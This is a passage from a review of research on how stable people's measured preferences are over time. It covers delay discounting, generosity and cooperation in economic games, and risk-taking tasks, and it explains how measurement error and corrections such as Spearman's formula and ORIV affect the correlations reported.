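Psychologists study the same choices under the name "delay discounting" and have retested them more often than economists have. The table shows the studies in Chuang and Schechter's review that have a known correlation, with a correction to the interval for Meier and Sprenger.

| Participants | Interval | Correlation |
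|---|---|---|
| 961 people on the edge of a city in Mali | 1 week | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| 53 Dutch students | 5 to 10 weeks | 0.61 to 0.68 |
| 336 to 516 Americans | 1 week to 14 months | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| 46 to 81 American students | 1 to 12 months | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| 95 to 123 Tsimane' people in Bolivia | 3 to 12 months | 0.004 to 0.46 |
| 250 low-income Americans | 1 year | 0.40 |

In comparisons of more than 100 people, the correlations range from 0.09 to 0.68. The lowest come from the Tsimane'. Their choices became more repeatable after the first of four rounds, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain part of the difference. In Chuang and Schechter's own panel in Paraguay, people's choices about delay were only weakly related over time.

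The American students come from a 2009 study by Kirby, who paid them for some of their choices. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* gives the study's correlations as 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year, slightly different from the range in the table. Only 46 students remained for the one-year comparison.

Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, pooled 39 samples and found an average test-retest correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher for adults, for money and for retests within a month. Their average also includes probability discounting, which measures how quickly a reward loses value as it becomes less likely.

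The highest retest correlations come from *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting* (2023), in which 680 people recruited online answered the Monetary Choice Questionnaire about every three months for two years. Scores from any two rounds correlated at 0.78 or higher, with an average of 0.83. Familiarity with the questions may have raised these correlations. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, a phone-based study of 97 people, the same questionnaire had a retest correlation of 0.51.

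Group averages can also change over time. In *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) tested 413 adults in 2009 and retested 182 of them in 2010. They adjusted their estimates to represent the adult population, including people who declined to take part or dropped out. The average discount rate fell from 10.9% to 7.5% a year, and β was close to 1 both times.

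A Dane with these average rates would change his plans even if he had no present bias. In 2009, he would prefer 3,000 kroner in 2010 to 3,270 kroner in 2011, because 9% interest is too little. By 2010 he would accept 7.5%, so he would wait for the larger sum. Ben also reversed his choice, but his preferences were stable. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to question the same person on two dates.

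Halevy asked Canadian students twice, four weeks apart, to make choices about a one-week delay in payment. According to Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos, between 44% and 68% made the same choice both times, depending on the payment and on how Halevy treated possible indifference. On average, the students were more impatient the second time.

### Why the rate can move when patience does not

Discount rates vary greatly between studies. In *Measuring time and risk preferences*, Wölbert and Riedl (2013) found that the Dutch students in the table above had a typical rate of about 0.8% a day. Compounded over a year, that is roughly 1,900%, compared with 75% in Boston and 10.9% in Denmark. A student who applied this rate to everything would value 100 euros in a year at 5 euros today. Differences in patience alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

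Measured patience is unstable partly because it depends on people's access to cash. People who are short of cash and can't borrow take the sooner payment however patient they are, while people who can borrow and save freely should compare the interest offered for waiting with the bank's rate. In one study that Chuang and Schechter describe, low-income Americans showed more present bias about money before payday than after it, but made similar choices about non-monetary rewards at both times. A change in patience should have shifted both kinds of choice.

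In Mali, Dean and Sautmann visited household heads every week and found that they were more impatient after a misfortune. Between 64% and 69% repeated the previous week's choice. A misfortune uses up savings, so the greater impatience could, here too, reflect a change in cash needs. This possibility also limits what we can conclude from the Boston study, because a yearly tax record would not show a bad week.

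Doubts about payment can look exactly like present bias. Suppose someone has a monthly δ of 0.95 and no present bias, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the researcher will never send a delayed payment. Leaving risk aversion aside, she values $50 in a month at 0.9 × 0.95 × $50 = $42.75 in cash today. If the payments are six and seven months away, she doubts both equally, so she values $50 in seven months the same as $47.50 in six. Her answers imply a β of 42.75/47.50 = 0.9. If she trusts the researcher by the second visit, her measured β will rise to 1 even though her preferences haven't changed.

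Meier and Sprenger dealt with this by mailing every payment, including those due "today", with a guarantee from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Nobody could therefore have the money at once, which may have hidden some present bias. They still found plenty of it, whereas Wölbert and Riedl paid the immediate amounts in cash and found none. Wölbert and Riedl's participants were mostly business and economics students with bank accounts, which may matter more than the postal delay.

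The discount rate also depends on the shape of the utility function. So far, the calculations have assumed that utility is linear, so that $50 is worth exactly 50/35 times as much as $35. Most people's utility is probably concave, and the extra $15 then adds less than this. Turning it down takes less impatience. If Ben has a CRRA coefficient of 0.24, the ratio for his choice between today and next month becomes

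(35/50)^0.76 ≈ 0.76,

instead of 0.70. The monthly interest he is refusing, measured in utility, falls from 43% to 31%. If r changed between two visits, a researcher who assumed linear utility would mistake this for a change in patience. Harrison and colleagues therefore gave the Danes lottery choices on both dates and estimated utility and discounting together. This relies on the same curvature applying to risky money and delayed money.

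### Choice lists, split budgets and questionnaires

A convex time budget accounts for the curvature of utility without using lotteries. Participants divide a sum between two dates, and money left for the later date earns interest. Suppose each dollar left for a month grows to $1.25, and a participant chooses to receive the same amount on both dates. An extra dollar is then equally useful on either date, so her monthly discount factor δ must be 1/1.25 = 0.8, whatever the curvature of her utility. Researchers can estimate the curvature from how sharply she shifts money when the interest rate changes. If her utility were linear, any change from that rate would lead her to put everything on one date.

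*Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) gave this task to 2,266 people every day during part of 2020. Their measured patience changed from day to day, partly in line with the daily change in national Covid-19 hospitalizations, although averages over longer periods looked stable. The link to hospitalizations means the changes were not pure noise, but worries about income could explain it. Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also found systematic changes within individuals over short periods, which a single measurement would miss.

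Other formats also give fairly good retest results. In *Delay discounting rates are temporally stable*, 53 people bid in auctions for delayed payments instead of choosing from pairs, and their discount rates correlated at 0.75 over two weeks. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, a computer chose each question for 58 students based on their previous answers. Agreement within a single visit was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 for a simpler procedure, so random error can explain little of the variation within a visit.

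A stricter test is whether different formats rank people in the same order. In the phone-based study, the Monetary Choice Questionnaire and two new formats had correlations of 0.57 to 0.76 with each other in the first phase, well above the 0.22 to 0.37 that Holzmeister and Stefan found between lottery tasks. When both the format and the phase differed, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.65, averaging 0.44. That average comes closest to isolating a lasting trait, because neither a shared format nor a temporary mood affecting both measurements can inflate it.

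Tasoff and Zhang (2022), in *The Performance of Time-Preference and Risk-Preference Measures in Surveys*, compared 15 hypothetical measures of time preference and 36 of risk preference in a panel whose members had answered more than 400 surveys between them. A single factor explained the time measures well, whereas the risk measures needed several. They judged each measure by how well it predicted economic behaviour and how much it added to other information about a person. The best time measure was a series of choices that closes in on the point of indifference, and the best risk measure was a self-rating.

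People's choices about money agree better with each other than with at least one questionnaire about self-control. Wölbert and Riedl's students also completed a standard impulsiveness scale, and their total scores were almost uncorrelated with their discount rates (−0.03). Only the questions about saving and spending were related to the rates, with a correlation of just under 0.2. Either the scale measures something other than patience, or a discount rate for money is a poor measure of patience in general.

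Whether the payments are real seems to matter less. Chuang and Schechter found no pattern of greater stability in studies that paid participants, although those studies also differed in other ways. The type of reward may matter somewhat more. Gelino and colleagues found that discounting was measured more reliably for money than for other rewards, but *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes several studies in which discounting of food was also highly repeatable over weeks. Food is arguably the better test of present bias, since someone who takes money today may not spend it until next month.

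*Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* measured how quickly a reward loses value as it takes more work to earn, and found retest correlations of 0.43 to 0.73. These correlations describe aversion to work rather than to waiting, so they don't show whether people are equally patient about chores and money.

### Is patience more stable than risk preference?

Comparisons are fairest when the same people complete both kinds of measure over the same interval. The table includes the one-week retest by Falk and colleagues.

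| Participants | Interval | Time preference | Risk preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 people (Falk and colleagues) | 1 week | 0.67 | 0.35, experiment |
| 53 students (Wölbert and Riedl) | 5 to 10 weeks | 0.61 to 0.68 | 0.36 to 0.68, lotteries |
| *Moderate Stability* participants | Three dates | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.61, probability discounting |
| 113 people (Meier and Sprenger) | 1 year | 0.49 | 0.58, self-rating |

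When both are measured by choices, time preference is usually somewhat more repeatable than risk preference. The samples are small and some of the ranges overlap, but delay discounting was also more reliable than probability discounting in Gelino and colleagues' much larger collection. The advantage disappears when risk preference is measured by self-rating. In Boston, the self-rating was slightly more repeatable, even though the figure for time preference pools single choices and is probably too high.

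Much of the gap between the two kinds of choice may come from noise, because behavioural risk measures had low reliability in the panels that Bagaïni and colleagues pooled. A choice between $35 today and $50 next month involves no probabilities, which may make it easier to answer the same way twice. These studies can't show whether patience itself lasts longer than risk preference, because they cover two years at most, while the risk panels cover up to twenty.

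## How stable are generosity, trust and cooperation?

People who are more generous or cooperative than others tend to stay that way for years, but the tendency is weak. In larger studies, correlations over time are mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. How much people give in an experiment also depends on who will find out and what else they could have done with the money, so it is hard to say which choices show how generous they are.

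### Four games

Most of the evidence comes from four games, usually played for real money.

- In the dictator game, where the second person has no say, a purely selfish dictator keeps everything.
- The ultimatum game gives the second person a veto. A proposer offers part of, say, 10 euros, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who rejects 2 euros is paying 2 euros to punish an unfair offer. A generous offer is harder to interpret, because the proposer may only fear rejection.
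- In the trust game, a trustor sends any part of a sum to a trustee. The experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. The amount sent depends on trust, but also on altruism and on willingness to take a risk.
- In the public-goods game, members of a group choose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally.

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, used a public-goods game with groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens, and someone who contributed c tokens earned

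20 − c + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together).

Each person ends up with 20 tokens if all four keep their tokens, and 32 if all four contribute everything. But each person loses 0.6 tokens for every token she contributes, whatever the others do. Two people face the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where each can only cooperate or defect.

### Eight years in rural Paraguay

Chuang and Schechter followed villagers in Paraguay with surveys and games in 2002, 2007, 2009 and 2010. In the surveys, villagers reported, for example, what share of their fellow villagers they trusted and whether they would retaliate against someone who had put them in a difficult position. In 2002 they played a trust game in which the trustor had two thirds of a day's wage to send or keep. They played four versions of the dictator game in 2007 and again in 2009. In 2010 they could pay to reward or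 fine someone who had shared money with them.

The number of players ranged from 119 to 371, but many took part only once, so each comparison between years covers just 33 to 140 people.

| Measure | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: trust in people in the world | 2 to 5 years | 0.06 to 0.28 |
| Survey: trust in people in the village | 2 to 8 years | 0.14 to 0.53 |
| Survey: trust in closest neighbours | 2 to 5 years | 0.27 to 0.46 |
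| Survey: three other social questions | 2 to 5 years | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Same dictator game, played twice | 2 years | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| Trust game, then dictator game | 5 years | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| Trust game, then reward or fine | 8 years | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Patience, hypothetical payments | 2 years | 0.43 |
| Risk taking | 2 to 5 years | −0.06 to 0.07 |

Survey answers were more stable than choices in the games. Chuang and Schechter call the answers extremely stable, but 8 of the 14 survey correlations are below 0.3. Answers to more specific questions tended to be more stable. For example, trust in neighbours was usually more stable than trust in people in general.

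Giving in a dictator game did not predict giving in the same game two years later, but the amount sent in the trust game did predict dictator giving five years later. Small samples may explain this odd result. Giving in the anonymous dictator game had a correlation over time of −0.11 among 41 people, which is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.2. That range rules out high stability, but not the weak stability found elsewhere.

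Villagers behaved more predictably as a group than as individuals. In both years, they gave least on average when the recipient was a random household that would never learn who gave, and most when they picked the recipient and the recipient would find out.

Chuang and Schechter suggest that the tasks were too hard for many participants, who had a median of five years of schooling. The risk questions support this. Participants could take 50,000 guaraníes for sure or an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble could not pay less than the sure amount, but 19% of people in 2007 and 27% in 2009 turned it down, even after a second explanation. If as many again misunderstood but happened to pick the gamble, 38% of people in 2007 and 54% in 2009 didn't understand the question. The stability in patience also came entirely from the younger and better-educated halves of the sample.

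Other results fit confusion less well as an explanation. Leaving out people who had turned down the risk-free gamble did not make risk choices more stable, and the better-educated half was no more consistent about risk than the rest. Chuang and Schechter say that even this half had little schooling by the standards of other studies. Confusion is a plausible source of noise in Paraguay, but their data don't show that it was the main one.

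Experience with the games also affected later play. One man who sent everything in the 2002 trust game and got nothing back told the researcher five years later that he had learned his lesson. Trustors whose partners had returned more in 2002 gave more as dictators in 2007. Their luck in 2002 did not affect the gifts they made in everyday life, so Chuang and Schechter think that participants had learned what was normal in these games.

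Changes in income, thefts and illness had no systematic effect on patience or social preferences, just as they had no detectable effect on risk choices. The one fairly consistent exception was that people gave less in the games if their household had lost more days of work or school to illness. Chuang and Schechter point out that yearly data could miss an effect that wears off within weeks or months.

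A larger shock may have lasting effects. Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of Individual and Social Preferences in Rural Settings*, surveyed 1,262 farming households in Guatemala every year from 2019 to 2022. On a scale from 1 to 4, average distrust of other people rose from 2.99 before the Covid-19 pandemic to about 3.5, and stayed there. The interviews switched from in person to telephone after 2019, but this probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since distrust rose more in 2020 in places with more infections. Respondents also became more convinced each year through 2022 that others would not help them. Both questions concern beliefs about other people, so the answers could have changed even if respondents remained just as generous.

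### A village bridge in Vietnam

Few researchers have retested social preferences. The table shows the studies in Chuang and Schechter's review that have a known correlation.

| Participants | Interval | Game or preference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 Vietnamese households | 6 years | Public goods | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| 22 German students | 1 year | Trust | 0.69 |
| 40 German students | 3 months | Altruism | 0.09 to 0.48 |
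| 40 German students | 3 months | Prisoner's dilemma, one player moving first | −0.15 to 0.56 |

With only 22 students, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. The Vietnamese study is much larger. *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Pham, 2012), an earlier version of that study, describes four occasions on which nearly every household in one village could contribute to a common good.

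- In 2005, the village council collected money for a bridge. Collectors showed each household a list of who had already given and how much. Almost half of the households gave nothing.
- In 2009, a charity gave each household 400,000 dong, about a fifth of a typical month's income, to keep or put towards a better bridge. Only 2% contributed nothing.
- In 2010, the council asked for volunteers to connect the new bridge to the road, and about three quarters of households did no work.
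- In 2011, the households played a public-goods game that had nothing to do with the bridge.

The correlations between these occasions ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. Households that used the bridge most had a selfish reason to contribute each time, which could have produced correlations without stable generosity. But contributions in the 2011 game correlated with those in 2005 (0.20) and 2009 (0.28), and these correlations largely persisted after adjustment for bridge use and other characteristics.

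The highest correlation, 0.37, was between money given in 2005 and work done in 2010, the only two occasions when neighbours could find out who had contributed. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that some households may be consistently more sensitive to social pressure, which would be a stable trait distinct from generosity.

The long gaps between occasions were useful because people can feel entitled to be selfish soon after a good deed, or want to compensate after a bad one. If two dictator games took place on the same day, these reactions could hide a stable difference between people.

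Carlsson and colleagues argue that even low correlations can come from completely fixed preferences. Imagine that half the population never gives to charity and the other half gives with a probability of 20% whenever someone asks. On any occasion, 10% of people give. The share who give on two particular occasions is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, compared with 1% if the two decisions were unrelated. The correlation is therefore

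(0.02 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11.

Nobody's type changes in this example, but a single observation still reveals little about anyone who doesn't give. People whose generosity does change over time could produce the same figure.

### Free riders and conditional cooperators

How much a person contributes to a common pool depends partly on what she expects others to do. Someone who wants to match the others will contribute a lot one month and little the next if her expectations change, even if her preference stays the same. Volk and colleagues largely removed this problem by having participants fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens.

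Students filled in a table of contributions three times over five months, and researchers sorted their answers into types. Conditional cooperators contributed more when others did, free riders never contributed, and the rest followed some other pattern.

| Type | Start | After two and a half months | After five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| Free rider | 25% | 19% | 19% |
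| Other | 17% | 21% | 25% |

The share of students of each type hardly changed, but many individuals switched type. From one session to the next, 66% of the students kept their type, compared with about 43% if types had been random. Half of the 68 students who completed all three sessions had the same type throughout, compared with about 22% expected by chance. Predicting that every student would be a conditional cooperator in the last session would have been right 56% of the time, compared with 69% for predicting that each student would repeat their previous type.

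Free riding was at first less stable than conditional cooperation. By the second session, more than half of the initial free riders had changed type, mostly to conditional cooperation, while about three quarters of the conditional cooperators had kept theirs. In one of the German studies in Chuang and Schechter's review, by contrast, 43% of students made the same choice in all three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and that choice was always the selfish one.

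Students who described themselves in the first session as warm and sympathetic, rather than critical and quarrelsome, were more likely to be conditional cooperators in all three sessions. This suggests that a student's type reflects something about them outside the game.

### Does generosity carry over from one game to another?

Economists often explain behaviour in all these games with a dislike of inequality. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a person who gets x while another gets y has the utility

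U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The parameter α measures how much a person minds having less than the other person, and β measures how much she minds having more. Each euro a dictator gives away from her 10 euros narrows the gap by 2 euros, so she should split the money equally if β is above 0.5 and keep all of it if β is lower. A responder who accepts 2 euros out of 10 gets a utility of 2 − 6α, so she should reject the offer if α is above 1/3.

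The same β applies to the public-goods game. In Volk and colleagues' version, contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6 and narrows the gap with every other member by 1, so only someone with a β above 0.6 should contribute. A person who keeps everything in the dictator game should therefore contribute nothing to the pool.

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) tested predictions of this kind by having the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. The model predicted the group's behaviour but was less accurate for individuals. It seemed to capture different motives in different games, and people who had one of these motives were not much more likely to have the others.

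A model can fit a group's behavior without fitting that of its members. Suppose it predicts that 40% of people will share as dictators and that the same people will contribute to the pool. If 40% share and 40% contribute, the prediction matches the group totals, even if the two sets of people overlap only by chance.

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion with Americans recruited online. They found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, which they called the "cooperative phenotype". In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) looked for the same pattern in data on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The correlation between dictator giving and public-goods contributions was 0.22 in the Norwegian sample, 0.31 in the American one, and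 0.12 to 0.13 in the smaller Swedish and Austrian ones.

These results are compatible with those of Blanco and colleagues, who tested the inequality model's much stronger claim that one value of β predicts what each person does in both games. A cooperative phenotype requires only that people who are generous in one game are somewhat more likely to be generous in another. With a correlation of 0.22, whichever of two people gives more as a dictator will also contribute more to the pool about 57 times in 100.

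The tendency did last for several months. Four months later, Norwegians who had given nothing in both games cooperated at about 30% of the maximum, compared with about 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given all of it. Reigstad and colleagues report that 71% of individual responses were highly stable, but their threshold was so lenient that someone who gave 50% of the money on one date and 20% on the next would have counted as highly stable.

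In Norway, giving in a dictator game had a correlation of 0.25 with giving four months later in a similar game that added a threat of punishment. Its correlation with public-goods contributions was almost as high. The correlations therefore seem to be low less because the games differed than because each game recorded only one decision, which is a noisy measure of generosity.

Willingness to punish a selfish player by reducing their earnings, however, was unrelated to most measures of cooperation in Norway, even though punishing cost nothing there. The American study had found no relationship either. A person's "social preference" is therefore unlikely to be a single quantity.

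In a study published in 2019, Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk reduced the noise of single decisions by having students in Zurich make more than a hundred choices between two ways of dividing money with another person. A statistical model sorted the students into three types: about 40% were strongly altruistic, about half were moderately altruistic, and a small group disliked being behind but was otherwise selfish. The types were much the same when the students returned about three months later. They also predicted behaviour in other games, including trust games, and estimating each student's preferences separately improved the predictions only slightly. This is the best evidence here that social preferences last and carry over between games, though it covers only students and a few months.

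### Giving when taking is allowed

In the standard dictator game, the most selfish option is to give nothing. In an experiment published in 2007, John List gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide, and about 70% of dictators gave something. Other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and only about 35% of them gave anything. When dictators could take all of the recipient's $5, about 10% gave anything.

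This is hard to reconcile with a fixed taste for giving. Suppose a woman most likes to give $2, and likes other options less the further they are from that. She would rather give nothing than take $1, so being allowed to take $1 shouldn't change what she gives. If people chose by ranking the possible divisions of the money, about half of those who would normally give would have to like taking $1 best but still prefer giving something to giving nothing, and few people are likely to have such a ranking.

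Nicholas Bardsley found a similar reversal in experiments published in 2008. He thought it likely that dictator giving is partly an artefact of the experiment. Participants who can only give money or keep it may conclude that the researcher expects them to give, and they may infer a different purpose from a different set of options.

People may also have a lasting wish not to behave badly. Keeping all the money is the meanest thing a person can do in the standard game, but it looks restrained when she could also have taken money from the recipient. This explanation doesn't require her to be purely selfish, and many of List's dictators left the recipient with more than they had to. It also fits the evidence from Paraguay and Vietnam that being observed matters. But her taste would then be for acting decently by the standards of the situation, and researchers could measure it only by looking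 at both the amount she gave and the options she turned down. If she gave $2 in the standard game every year for a decade, a researcher who never changed the options would wrongly conclude that she had a fixed taste for giving.

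## How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

Measurement error explains much of the disagreement between similar lottery tasks, but only a small part of the gap between lottery tasks and self-ratings. In a typical risk task, about half of the variation between people's scores is noise. When researchers estimate how closely two tasks would agree without this noise, some pairs agree fairly well, while others still seem to measure different things.

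### Why noise lowers a correlation

Suppose two tasks measure the same preference, and each person's score is that preference plus a random error. Scores on each task have a variance of 100, of which 60 comes from the preference and 40 from error. The errors in one task are unrelated to those in the other, so the scores share only the variance of 60 that comes from the preference. The correlation between the scores is therefore 60/100, or 0.6, even though both tasks measure the same thing.

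In general, random error adds to the variance of each measure but not to what the two measures share. If the measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

The psychologist Charles Spearman turned this into a correction in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂).

With two reliabilities of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.6 becomes 1, and one of 0.3 becomes 0.5.

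Testing more people doesn't remove the bias caused by measurement error. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, simulated two measures of the same trait, each with 40% noise. Without noise, the correlation would have been 1, but it averaged 0.60 with both 100 and 1,000 participants. The larger sample only made the estimate more precise.

The correction removes random error but not method effects. In the earlier example, where a score combines trait, method, occasion and random error, two methods used on different days correlated at 0.40, and each had a retest correlation of 0.65. Spearman's formula gives 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62, even though both methods measure the same trait. A corrected correlation below 1 could therefore mean that people have two preferences, or that they have one preference that the two methods distort differently.

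### Using one noisy answer to clean up another

Gillen and colleagues developed a version of the correction, called "obviously related instrumental variables" (ORIV), for experiments in which people are asked the same thing twice. An instrument here is a second variable that helps isolate the reliable part of the first.

Suppose that each extra point of true risk tolerance leads students to hold 0.5 percentage points more of their savings in shares. The students take a risk test twice, and its reliability is 0.6. Errors pushed up some of the scores of those who scored 10 points above average on the second test, so their true tolerance is only about 6 points above average, and so is their average score on the first test. They hold 3 percentage points more in shares than the average student. Dividing 3 by the 10 points from the second test gives an effect of 0.3, which is too small, but dividing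 it by the 6 points from the first test gives the correct 0.5.

ORIV applies this idea in several steps.

1. Use the second score to predict the first, and relate the outcome to the predicted score.
2. Swap the two scores and repeat. In a limited sample the two results usually differ.
3. Stack both versions in one dataset and fit a single slope, which splits the difference. Each student now appears twice, so the calculation of the margin of error has to treat both rows as one person.
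4. If the outcome is also a noisy score that people gave twice, include both versions of it, which makes four rows per student.
5. To turn the slope into a correlation, multiply it by √(C₁/C₂). C₁ is the covariance between the two scores on the first measure, and C₂ is the same for the second. Two scores on one measure share only the preference, so their covariance estimates how much the preference varies without the error.

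In large samples, the result is the same as Spearman's. Both methods assume that a person's errors in the two answers are unrelated.

### Risk taking at Caltech

Gillen and colleagues applied ORIV to two surveys of Caltech undergraduates, conducted in autumn 2014 and spring 2015. The students earned money for their answers. More than 90% of the student body took part in each survey, and 786 students completed both.

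The students filled in price lists, chose from an Eckel-Grossman menu, rated their own willingness to take risks, and played two versions of the investment game, which Gillen and colleagues call the "project" task. Answers to the two versions correlated at 0.67, and answers to two price lists correlated at 0.58. The self-rating appeared once in each of the two surveys, and the two answers correlated at 0.62. Students did the menu only once, so Gillen and colleagues assumed it was as noisy as the measure they were comparing it with.

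| Pair of measures | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Project and menu | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Project and self-rating | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Menu and self-rating | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Price list and menu | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Price list and project | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Price list and self-rating | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The highest corrected correlation was 0.73 when Gillen and colleagues converted the answers into certainty equivalents, and 0.55 when they converted them into CRRA coefficients.

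They conclude that risk tasks are more closely related than earlier studies suggested, and that they fall into two sets. In one, people state what a lottery is worth to them, and in the other, they divide money between a safe option and a risky one.

The project and the menu are nearly the same task, which makes the best result less impressive. For example, the second lottery on Holzmeister and Stefan's menu pays 7.50 or 12 euros. Someone with 9 euros would face the same two outcomes if she put 1.50 into a project that either lost the money or tripled it. For the other five pairs, the correction raises the correlation by about half or more but leaves it at 0.41 or below. Unless the estimates of reliability are far too high, random error can't explain most of the disagreement within these pairs.

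The study provides stronger evidence that measurement error can make one attitude look like two. Many people dislike betting on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, and many also dislike betting on one whose mix is drawn at random. Among Caltech students, valuations of the two bets had a correlation of 0.65, which rose to 0.85 after correction for measurement error. This suggests that the students treated a randomly drawn mix much as they treated an unknown one.

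Noise in a control variable can have a similar effect. Given a choice between a fixed rate for each sum they solved and a winner-takes-all tournament, 40% of male students and 21% of female students chose the tournament. Adjusting for the students' performance and their guesses about their rank reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 11. Adjusting for 18 measures of risk aversion and overconfidence reduced it to 5, too small to distinguish from zero. Controlling for risk aversion with one or two noisy measures removes only part of its influence, and the rest can look like a separate taste for competition. In the journal version, *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019), Gillen and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore such errors may repeatedly mistake their effects for new phenomena.

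### About half of a risk score is noise

The Caltech figures imply that error accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the variance in a risk score. Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, put the share at about 50%. They used 16 datasets in which people did the same task twice in one session, so preferences had little time to change.

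The simplest estimate of measurement error uses the difference between each person's two scores. The preference is the same both times and cancels out, so the variance of the difference is twice the error variance. In Holt and Laury's original experiment, the error variance was 0.88 and the variance of the preference was 1.07, so error made up 45% of the total variance. Across the 16 datasets, error's share ranged from 37% to 60%, and no task was clearly better than the others. Ten of the datasets come from the same 78 people and four from another group of 208, so the evidence is narrower than it would be from 16 separate samples.

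If this estimate also applies to Holzmeister and Stefan's students, correcting for noise would raise the correlations between tasks from 0.22 to 0.37 up to 0.44 to 0.74. So noise could account for much of the disagreement between tasks, but not all of it.

Perez and colleagues also simulated experiments with 100 participants and this amount of noise. When risk aversion had a true effect of 0.25 on some outcome, ordinary regression gave an average estimate of about 0.14, and more than half of the simulated experiments failed to detect the effect at the 5% significance level. ORIV removed this bias, bringing the average estimate back to 0.25, but it still missed the effect 43% of the time with 100 participants and 15% of the time with 200.

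Self-ratings seem somewhat less noisy. About 500 Swedish twins answered the same risk questions twice, roughly a year apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.63 for general willingness to take risks and 0.67 for financial risks, compared with 0.48 for single choices between a lottery and a sure amount. These correlations may be below 1 partly because preferences really changed over the year. A common factor in the survey's five risk questions had a correlation of 0.86 with the general self-rating after correction. However, four of the five questions were about money, so we would expect them to agree.

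### When the errors are not independent

When a study asks the same question twice in one session, someone who misreads the first price list will probably misread the second, and someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it. The task then looks more reliable than it is, and the correction for measurement error is too small. This may be one reason why Perez and colleagues found much less noise than Bagaïni and colleagues, who reported an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioural measures, which implies that 75% of the variance is error.

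The Caltech data support the same conclusion. Two price lists in the same survey correlated at 0.58, but price lists half a year apart correlated at only about 0.24, or 0.42 after correction for measurement error. Either the students' attitudes changed a great deal in half a year, or much of what the two lists had in common was specific to the day of the survey. The project task was more stable, with a corrected correlation of 0.65 over the same period.

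If different tasks share an error, the correction instead overstates what they have in common. Suppose that in each of two tasks, a quarter of the variance comes from a lasting attitude that only that task measures, a quarter from how tired the person is that day, and half from random error. If people do both tasks on the same day, the scores correlate at 0.25 because both depend on tiredness. Repeating either task that day gives a reliability of 0.5. Spearman's formula then yields 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which looks like a substantial common preference even though the tasks share no lasting attitude. Repeating the tasks on another day would expose the mistake.

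Researchers can also introduce shared errors when they calculate scores. To measure dislike of betting on an unknown mix of balls, they usually subtract a person's value for that bet from her value for a bet with known odds. They measure dislike of betting on a randomly drawn mix in the same way. Suppose a woman values each of these two bets at 45 and the bet with known odds at 50, so both her scores are 5. If she carelessly writes 60 instead of 50, both scores rise to 15. Across many people, such slips produce a correlation between two attitudes that may be unrelated.

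*Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by asking for every value twice and adapting ORIV so that the scores it compared did not share an error. The corrected correlation between the two dislikes was 0.47 in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. That is well below the 0.85 at Caltech, although Caltech students are also an unusual group.

### Two attitudes to the same kind of lottery

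Chapman and colleagues asked how many separate attitudes underlie the quirks of choice that economists have documented. They used 21 measures of behaviour, nine of them about risk and uncertainty, and corrected for measurement error where they could. Erik Snowberg worked on both this study and the Caltech one, so the two don't come from rival research groups.

The risk measures that used ordinary lotteries fell into two groups.

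- The first contains certainty equivalents for lotteries with gains, losses or both, and the lowest price at which people would sell a lottery ticket they already owned.
- The second contains the highest price people would pay for a ticket. It also contains two measures that asked how large a lottery's prize would have to be to make it as good as a given alternative, such as a sure payment.

Measures within each group mostly agreed fairly well. For example, people with low selling prices also tended to have low certainty equivalents, with a correlation of 0.66. Agreement between the groups was poor. Buying and selling prices were almost unrelated, with a corrected correlation of −0.11. If people had a single attitude to risk, those who dislike risk would pay little for a lottery ticket and also accept little to sell one.

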